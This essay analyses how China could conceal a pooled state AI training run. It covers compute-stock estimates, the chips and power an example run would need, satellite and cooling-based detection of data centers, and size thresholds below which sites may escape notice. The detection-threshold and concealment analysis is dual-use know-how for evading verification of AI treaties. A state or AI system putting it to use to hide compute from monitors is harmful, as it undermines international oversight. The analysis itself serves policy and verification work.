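# How China could hide a state AI training effort, and what hiding it would cost

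## What Beijing would be hiding, and from whom

China's AI computing power belongs to many owners, including internet companies, telecom carriers, start-ups and state institutes. The government could in principle gather much of it to train one very capable AI model, and it could try to do so in secret. There is no public evidence that it has done this or plans to. The possibility still matters because other governments' choices about export controls, sabotage and arms control depend in part on whether they would notice such an effort.

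A *pooled run* is a single training run on chips that the state has gathered from many Chinese owners. Whether Beijing could hide one depends on what it has to hide and from whom.

### Training runs, chips and clusters

An AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer passes huge amounts of text, code and other data through the model and corrects the numbers slightly at each step, until the outputs are good enough. This process is called a training run, and it usually lasts weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer users' requests is a separate job called inference, though the same chips can do both.

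An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, makes the best-known ones, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. Developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster, using fast network links so that the chips can share one calculation. The building that houses, powers and cools them is a data center.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count misleads, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part count published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026, follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.77 H100e, and the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits,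 is 0.15.

The unit is based on peak speed, so it doesn't account for memory bandwidth. The H20 scores low but has so much bandwidth that it is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Peak speed also doesn't measure how well Huawei's software performs across a large cluster, which ChinaTalk treats as an open question.

### Three separate secrets

A "secret data center" can be secret in any of three ways. Outsiders may not know the site exists. They may know it exists but not whether its chips train a model or answer customers' requests. Or they may not know that many sites, under different owners and in different provinces, serve one project. Beijing could keep any one of these facts hidden even if another became known.

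Suppose the state takes control of half the chips at six commercial campuses that anyone can find on satellite images. The sites were never secret, but their new use stays hidden for a time because the operators still tell the public that the chips serve cloud customers, and the roofs and cooling towers look much the same from above either way. Then an engineer at one campus tells a reporter that it is training a very large model. This reveals how that campus is being used, but the reporter's story is about one company's model, and nothing in it points to the other five campuses.

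Conversely, if an official leaks a planning paper that contains no addresses, foreign governments learn that a national project exists but not which of China's data centers belong to it.

How much a leak matters depends on what the other government wants to do with it. A government would need to know where the sites are to sabotage the training run, but it could tighten export controls or speed up its own AI programme knowing only that the project exists. Hiding the buildings would therefore protect the chips from attack but would do little to prevent a political response once someone had revealed the project.

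Outsiders are unaware of many Chinese data centers simply because nobody announced them. *Active concealment*, by contrast, is a deliberate effort to remove or disguise a site's *signatures*, the observable traces of a data center such as cooling towers, heat, power lines and chip purchases.

### China's computing stock in late 2026

In the first half of ChinaTalk's count, Aqib Zakaria estimated supply by adding up the chips that Chinese buyers could have obtained by each route.

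| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The largest entry, chips that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia and elsewhere abroad, matters least for a pooled run because foreign operators can see how heavily the customer uses the chips and foreign governments can cut the customer off. Without these chips, the median falls to about 1.8 million H100e inside China.

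Other estimates are close to that figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e for chips smuggled through 2025 and describes this as roughly a third of the national total, which implies a total of about 2 million. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). If the official figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

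Nick Corvino wrote the other half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which works from demand. He estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He also estimated that inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work requires about 431,000 H100e.

To estimate training needs, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, equivalent to 1,300 chips running for 90 days. He raised the figure by half to allow for likely under-reporting, then scaled it up to cover five major labs, ten mid-sized ones, five state or military-adjacent actors and various specialised models. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, this requires about 128,000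 H100e.

The two pools total roughly 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as a minimum. He assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at any given moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between jobs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives about 2.8 million H100e, the same total as the supply count.

The agreement between the two counts is weaker support than it looks, because the 20% is a judgement based on conversations and on the range other people propose. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Corvino acknowledges that both counts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The supply count is more reliable, at least for chips inside the country.

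The demand count is more useful as a guide to where the chips for a pooled run would come from. If only about 128,000 H100e do dedicated training work, a state that wanted several hundred thousand would have to take most of them from other uses. Few customers would notice if four fifths of the national stock really is idle at any moment, but if the idle share is much smaller, cloud customers and app users would feel the loss.

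These figures are already old. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If China had kept that pace through 2026, the 1.8 million H100e inside the country would now be about 6 million. Corvino's lowest growth scenario, in which inference doubles, puts the national total at about 5 million by the end of the year. Slower growth is quite possible, because export controls limit imports and Huawei produces only about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). For December 2026, the public evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than 2 to 6 million H100e inside China.

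China's share of the world's AI computing power is easier to estimate than the absolute amount. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated China's share at about 10% of AI computing power and 18% of AI chips. The first share is smaller because China's chips are slower. The United States had acquired 72% of the capacity added since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. These figures fit the rule of thumb in *America and China*, an essay by the China analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, that America has roughly seven times China's computing power.

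Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes a much higher figure for China. The engineer Wu Hequan puts China's share at 21% and the United States' at 46%, but he was speaking of computing capacity in general, not just AI chips.

Nobody has published a full list of who owns the chips. Corvino counts ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as the five major labs, and together they probably hold a large share. Military holdings are the least documented. Corvino sets aside 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial uses combined, but he says he trusts this number least and notes that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace.

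### What China is building in the open

Much of the new capacity is public knowledge. In June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) first reported a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, is leading the drafting. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the plan would connect the scattered facilities into one grid by 2028 and that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology. The state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites.

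The money would come mainly from sovereign debt, and the 2028 date brings an earlier target forward by two years, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. The plan is in early discussions and its details could change, according to the Reuters text in The Standard's *China prepares US295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*.

If Beijing builds this grid, it will have many linked sites under two state-owned operators, with an innocent explanation for each link. That is much of what a pooled run needs. The grid would make such a run easier to organise and harder to tell apart from ordinary business, although the plan is not evidence of one.

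The computer maker Sugon has gone further and put its largest machine, the Sugon 8000, on show. The machine can link more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards. In *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, Wang and Ma (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times that visitors toured an exhibition hall devoted to it in Shanghai in July 2026, and that the physical system debuted at a national computing conference in October. Sugon says universities, companies and individual users will all have access through the national computing network.

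TechNode, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that will eventually draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. Outsiders therefore know about the site and its intended use before it is finished, but they have no way yet to confirm later that the use has stayed the same.

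### Who is watching

Open-source analysts work from material that anyone can buy or read, such as commercial satellite images, tenders, company documents and trade data. They are good at finding large sites. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus from satellite images but can only infer who uses it. Analysts also use trade data to estimate national totals. Epoch AI based its October figures mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. That method should work much less well for chips that Chinese firms make and package on the mainland.

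Journalists can learn from insiders what a site is used for or how it is connected to other sites, which photographs would not show. Insiders told Bloomberg about both the $295 billion blueprint and DeepSeek's chip order. But such leaks are unpredictable, and reporters often cannot check the details. Insiders who will discuss an industrial plan may also keep quiet about a classified project.

Chip suppliers know what they sold. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, so ChinaTalk could estimate legal Chinese purchases from their filings with fair confidence, and several Chinese chipmakers will have to disclose more as they go public. Suppliers know far less about what happens to chips after delivery, and they have no reliable information about chips smuggled into China. Cloud companies can see their customers' workloads but do not share the information. ChinaTalk asked the four major American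 providers what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer.

Washington is also losing this source of information. In testimony to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Chan (2026) cited figures from the market research firm IDC that put domestic chips at 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90% or more. If a pooled run used Ascend chips, Huawei would be the supplier that knew the most about it, and it would not share that knowledge with Washington.

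Foreign intelligence services can use everything the other observers use, plus agents, intercepted communications, computer intrusion and better satellites. Only they have a regular way to learn that separate sites belong to one project, because that fact is recorded mainly in orders, budgets and messages. They also seldom publish. ChinaTalk hopes the US government privately has a better estimate of Chinese computing power than ChinaTalk's own, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Outsiders can therefore infer little about what Washington knows from the lack of public evidence for a pooled run.

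### Why Beijing might hide a run, and why it might not

Fear of sabotage is the motive for secrecy covered most fully in the strategic literature. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already in a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals will disrupt any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Their methods could range from covert cyberattacks on the training to physical strikes on data centers. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to keep a training run's location secret, and perhaps its existence too.

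The same argument also gives a state a reason not to hide a large run. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to allow transparency into data centers, as one of several measures to keep the standoff stable. If rivals discover a large run that a state has hidden, they have good grounds to assume the worst.

Sanctions are a more immediate worry for Beijing. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese firms rent about a million H100 equivalents abroad, more than a third of the computing power they can use. American law does little to stop them. News of a state-run frontier project would help those in Washington who want to end these rentals and block further sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

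A visible run might also spur the United States to compete harder. Chan told the committee that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba had announced about $53 billion over three years. He thought the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. China would therefore gain little by announcing that such a race had begun.

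If China and the United States ever agreed to limit the size of training runs, Beijing would have another reason to hide one. A hidden run would let it keep the benefits of the agreement while breaking it, or insure itself against American cheating.

But publicity is also valuable to Beijing. Sugon's exhibition hall had an audience at home and abroad, and Chinese labs have won users around the world by releasing their models openly with detailed technical reports. A model that nobody knows about brings no prestige and deters no one. Beijing could hide the training and then announce the result, as states have done with weapons. The secret would then have to last only through the months of preparation and training.

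Recruitment is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Wang's essay explains that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. A pooled run could offer more computing power than any Chinese lab can. But researchers who joined would probably have to stop publishing, limit their travel and disappear from the field for a year or more, and the best of them have other offers. Their disappearance might itself attract notice. Each signature the state tries to remove also adds expense, delay and lost computing power.

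Chan doubts that China has a single grand AI project. He testified that Chinese policymakers use national programmes such as the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and that they do not aim at AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but he sees them as exceptions in an industry that focuses more on efficiency, adoption and robots. He does compare China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

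The open construction of 2026 mostly supports his view. A government builds a grid that serves hospitals, transport and city management when it wants AI in wide use, and DeepSeek's new chips are for answering users. But published policy is poor evidence about a secret programme, and the semiconductor drive shows that Beijing can concentrate money and talent on one technology when it feels threatened. It might do the same with AI if American systems gave Washington a clear military advantage. Until something like that happens, a pooled run would be a break with Chinese policy as outsiders know it, and an analyst who sees an ambiguous new campus in Inner Mongolia should start by assuming that it is what its owner says it is.

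## The size of the run to be hidden

The size of a pooled run largely determines how hard it would be to hide, and that size depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work. The *example run* in this section uses 500,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for 90 days. It is hypothetical, but it is about as large as the biggest runs that American labs have disclosed, and Huawei has sold enough chips to make it possible.

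### How much computing it does

Researchers measure a training run by counting the additions and multiplications that the chips perform:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Cottier and Bye, who studied Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, rate the 910C at 0.76 H100e, so half a million 910Cs equal 380,000 H100e. Each H100e can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, which gives the whole pool a peak speed of about 3.8 × 10^20 operations a second.

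No cluster trains at its peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and when one fails, many others may have to stop and restart from a saved copy. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that training uses. At 35%, the pool does about 1.3 × 10^20 useful operations a second. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, the run comes to about 10^27 operations, roughly 300 times the number DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model.

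The calculation uses 16-bit speed, even though the H100e scale is based on 8-bit speed. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format that roughly doubles the speed of chips that support it, but the 910C has no built-in FP8 support (Tech Buzz China, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*).

The 35% utilisation figure is the weakest number here. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30% in a similar calculation for Nvidia chips, whose software is more mature. Epoch AI has also described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. According to Tech Buzz China, the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, but the example run needs ten times as many. At 25% utilisation, the run would reach about 7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and would need 126 days to reach 10^27.

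Even the lower figure would have been a record in 2025. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's research vice-president Aidan Clark said the company pre-trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas, as 吕 (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. The GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell models, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal 250,000 H100e, or two thirds of the example run's chips. Neither report gives the length of the run. If it lasted 90 days at 35% utilisation, like the example run, Astra took about 7 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to twice that in 8-bit.

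So the example run would be at or near the frontier in 2026, but it would soon fall behind. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that trend had continued from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, a leading run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations. OpenAI's disclosed chip count suggests that Astra fell short of that, but PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 more GPUs online for the next model. A Chinese leadership that wanted to match the best American model of late 2027 would have to hide a run several times larger than the example.

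### How much electricity it draws

*IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and losses. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images that the four AI buildings on the Horinger campus have room for 286 MW of IT power. Three of the four were operating in November 2026, with about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

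Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the group's running record of the site, puts the three operating buildings at 42, 45 and 83 MW, or 170 MW together. It assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the surrounding development zone. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around it. Using three quarters of the 286 MW instead would give 1.9 kW per chip, which is too high because 286 MW is what the buildings could support if they were full.

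Chip efficiency is one of the inputs to Epoch's model, so the 1.5 kW figure is probably in part an assumption that helped produce the chip count. But it is close to a separate estimate from Tech Buzz China, which puts the draw of 16,000 Huawei chips installed in the company's CloudMatrix systems at about 23 MW, or 1.4 kW each.

At 1.5 kW per chip, the example run needs 0.75 GW of IT power. Cooling, transformers and backup systems add to that. A data center's total power divided by its IT power is called its *power usage effectiveness* (PUE). If the PUE is 1.25, a guess for a modern site in a cool climate, the total load is about 0.94 GW. A cramped or buried site would probably be less efficient, and at a PUE of 1.5 the total would be about 1.1 GW.

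Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, so the site or sites would have to get rid of about 0.94 GW of heat day and night. Over 90 days the run would use about 2 terawatt-hours of electricity.

The equipment also takes up a lot of room. Huawei's standard installation of the 910C puts 384 chips in 16 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Half a million chips would need about 1,300 such systems, or 21,000 racks. At the average load of Horinger's three working buildings, they would fill thirteen three-storey buildings.

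These quantities scale in proportion. Half the chips running for twice as long do the same amount of training and use the same total energy, but they need half the power, so the load that a state has to hide at any moment falls to about 0.47 GW.

### How much of China's stock it takes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so the example run would take 55% of them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put 910C shipments in 2025 at 653,000, so the run would take about nine months of shipments at that year's rate. Huawei has sold more chips since March, so the share would be lower by now.

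The 380,000 H100e would be only 6% to 19% of the 2 to 6 million inside China, but about three times what Corvino thought Chinese developers had set aside for training. The state would therefore have to take most of the chips from other work or divert new ones as Huawei delivered them.

The run would also be far too big for any single Chinese site that outsiders know of. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e in operation, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. The example run would need nearly five times Horinger's capacity. The 90% range for that capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the multiple could be from about three to eleven.

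DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia doesn't much change this in the near term. Its 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips would equal about 78,000 H100e, roughly one more Horinger. TechNode notes that these chips would use only part of the site's eventual capacity, but that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

American companies have much larger data centers. The largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, holds 1.5 million H100e according to Epoch AI, though Cottier and Bye's comparison with Horinger implies about 1.1 million. By either estimate, the example run would fit in a third of it. In China, a single hidden site for the run would have to be several times larger than any AI data center known to be operating there. The alternative is to spread the run over several sites, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

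### How better chips shrink the problem

The computing power a state needs determines what it has to hide, so the choice of chip matters a great deal. The figures below are again for 10^27 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

| Chip and arithmetic | Chips needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 500,000 | 0.75 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 16-bit | 780,000 | 1.4 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 8-bit | 390,000 | 0.7 GW |
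| Nvidia B200 or B300, 16-bit | 152,000 | 0.33 GW |
| Nvidia B200 or B300, 8-bit | 76,000 | 0.16 GW |

Using Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, can make the site bigger. The 950DT figures, about 0.5 H100e and 1.8 kW per chip, are calculated from Epoch AI's projection for a sixth building at Horinger, due to open in early 2028. If the 950DT can train in 8-bit arithmetic, it roughly matches the 910C, but it doesn't reduce the load by much. A large improvement isn't close either. Huawei's main long-term plan for faster chips is to stack their circuits vertically, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend chip built this way until 2030.

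Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 2.3 times the performance per watt of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, so using Nvidia's chips would cut the site's IT load from 0.75 GW to about 0.33 GW. Epoch estimates in its article on decentralised training that 10 GW would support about 3.7 million GB200 chips, or 2.7 kW each with all overheads. At that rate the whole site would draw about 0.41 GW, which matches 0.33 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25.

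With 8-bit training on Nvidia chips, the entire run would fit into the power that Horinger's three buildings already draw. In practice the power saving would be smaller, because developers keep some of the calculation in more precise formats. Beijing would also need to obtain about 190,000 H100e of the newest Nvidia hardware for the 8-bit case, while smuggled chips of all kinds total roughly 660,000 H100e. A state willing to buy or seize chips from many owners could plausibly gather enough, though many of the smuggled chips are older and less efficient.

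An analyst who looks only for gigawatt sites could therefore miss a training run that uses smuggled chips. Huawei chips would be easier for China to obtain, but it would be harder to find a site that could hold enough of them for the run.

### What counts as a cost of hiding

A frontier run is expensive whether or not anyone hides it. Epoch estimates the capital cost of Horinger's three working buildings and their equipment at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. At that rate, a pool the size of the example run would cost about $30 billion. *Concealment cost* is only what hiding adds to the cost of an open run. It consists of lost computing, delay, extra capital and output given up elsewhere.

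A hidden arrangement loses computing when it gets less training out of the same chips, for instance because the links between them are slower or because operators have to pause the work. Suppose that hiding the example run lowers utilisation by 20%, from 35% to 28%. If nothing else changes, the run reaches only 8 × 10^26 operations. To get back to 10^27, the state can increase either the time or the number of chips by 25%, training for 112.5 days instead of 90 or using 625,000 chips instead of 500,000.

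The extra chips would need about 0.19 GW of IT power, more than all of Horinger draws today, and would cost about $7.5 billion at Horinger's prices. The state could respond to the loss by accepting a weaker model or a delay, or by adding chips, and an analyst should count the loss only once, in whichever form the state chooses.

The penalty rises quickly as utilisation falls. If concealment halves utilisation, the run takes either 180 days or a million chips, which is more 910Cs than Huawei had sold by March 2026. Whether a quoted loss is relative or in percentage points also matters. A fall of 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%, would stretch the run to 210 days.

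Extra capital means whatever the state must buy or build only because the run is secret, such as excavated halls, a dedicated power plant or a second set of network links. Chips count only if hiding the run requires more of them.

Output given up is the work that chips, power and people would otherwise have done, and it can be large even for a run that nobody is hiding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a large scale-up in training would have tied up about half of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI had at the time for three months. He called the idea "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them for users and experiments.

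An open pooled run in China would displace the same kind of work, so only the additional loss is due to concealment. If the state moved all the chips to hidden sites and they stood idle for a month each way, the owners would lose them for 150 days instead of 90.

Delay probably matters most, because rivals keep improving in the meantime. A 20% loss of utilisation adds 22.5 days to the run. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about 10% in that time, which is a tolerable setback. Building new sites would take much longer. Horinger's buildings took about two years each, on average, from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and at the same growth rate the largest runs become 25 times larger in two years. A state that waited for purpose-built hidden sites before training would need to plan for a much larger run than the one it wants today.

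There is also a limit to how far the training run can be extended. Developers who start later have better hardware and algorithms, and Epoch AI has used estimates of how quickly these improve to calculate how long a run can last before it makes more sense to start later. Beijing could halve the power load by training for 180 days instead of 90, but it could not keep extending the run until the load was too small to notice.

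## How a large training effort shows itself

The size at which a data center becomes noticeable depends on what outsiders are looking for. Analysts can use satellite images to identify most data centers that draw more than about 10 MW, roughly a hundredth of what the example run would draw. Other traces hardly depend on the size of any one building. The project would have to obtain half a million chips, and thousands of people would work on it, whether it used one building or a hundred.

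Any plan for hiding the run therefore has to make each site small or ordinary enough to escape notice, keep anyone from working out where the chips went, and limit how many people could talk. Splitting the run into small sites makes them harder to notice but does little to hide the chip records or reduce the number of people who know.

### Construction

A data center is easiest to find during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the stages visible from above. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install substations and cooling equipment. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared ground and new roofs. A sharper commercial image taken before the roof goes on may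 also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

Images can also show that an owner's claim is wrong. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

But the analyst already knew where Ajman was. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and searches often start with a written source. The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers at Epoch AI then scanned the county on Google Earth, found a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A secret site would have no newspaper story to narrow the search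 to one county.

Larger sites are easier to identify. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive outline. A purpose-built site for the example run would be far larger than that, and its construction would be visible for about two years. A state that used the chips where they already stood would build almost nothing, so outsiders would learn little about the effort by looking for new construction.

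### Cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a data center's size from its cooling equipment, which gives a measure of its power. The researchers first look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

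The researchers then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI has fitted equations to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and these convert the measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Two more steps give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

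The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE (the PUE at full capacity) of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit document. Assuming an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the building could support about 191 MW of IT power and would draw about 230 MW in total. If the example run occupied one site, it would need 25 to 31 towers of this size.

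The estimates are good enough to tell a large site from a small one. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for the building.

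Cooling equipment shows what a building could support, but analysts need other clues to tell whether the building is running. In one image of Huawei's Horinger campus, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant the blades were turning.

Cottier and Bye also used cooling to rule buildings out. The campus's northern zone has nearly the same three-storey buildings as the other two zones but far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded it probably holds no powerful AI chips. That inference is sensible if the owner isn't hiding anything, but it would also rule out a building that held such chips if the owner had moved its cooling out of sight.

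The method already misses some ordinary data centers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

### How small a site has to be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size at which each method of finding hidden AI chips stops working. The paper concerns an international agreement to limit AI development, but a foreign government looking for a pooled run would face the same physical limits. It assumes about 1 kW for each H100, or about 100 MW for 100,000 of them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the same number of H100s nearer 150 MW because it counts the servers and network equipment around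 the chips.

| Computing power | Approximate load | What shows from outside | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100–150 MW | A campus with its own substation, generators and large cooling arrays | Few sites other than large data centers |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a small building | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
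| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e is easier to spot than one with 1,000 because of its cooling. It fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same chillers as a hotel.

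The best direct evidence for a threshold near 10 MW comes from a program Joshua Clymer released in 2025, which uses satellite images to identify whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The test was very small, and its sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the program examined or how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data center. In a search of a whole country, mistaking even one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings. None of the sites was known to be deliberately hidden, so the test measures how well the program finds data centers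 that nobody tried to disguise.

Huawei's chips make a site easier to find. The 910C uses about 1.5 kW to provide 0.76 H100e, or roughly 2 kW per H100e, so a site full of them reaches 10 MW at about 5,000 H100e. To keep every site below 10 MW, the example run would need 75 to 95 sites, depending on whether the limit includes cooling.

As chips improve, more computing power will gradually fit under the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 2.5 times as much computing power after two years. Huawei's chips have been improving more slowly, so this trend should help Beijing mainly if it can get foreign chips.

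Koopmanschap and Barten also considered *active concealment*, and concluded that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner tried hard to disguise them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. This is a judgement, as they ran no tests on disguised sites, and they describe the uncertainty as large. The example run would use nearly four times as much computing power as the top of their range. With Huawei chips, it would need at least five times as much electricity as 100,000 H100s. If their judgement is right, a single site for the whole run would be much harder to hide than anything they thought plausible, but several sites of 50,000 H100e would each fall within their range.

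### Heat, power lines and network links

Satellites with thermal sensors can detect the heat a data center gives off. SatVu, which sells thermal images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they show when a data center starts operating. There is little public evidence about how small a site such satellites can pick out. A single site giving off 0.94 GW would be a strong heat source, but so are power stations and steelworks. Thermal images are therefore most useful for checking whether a suspected data center is running.

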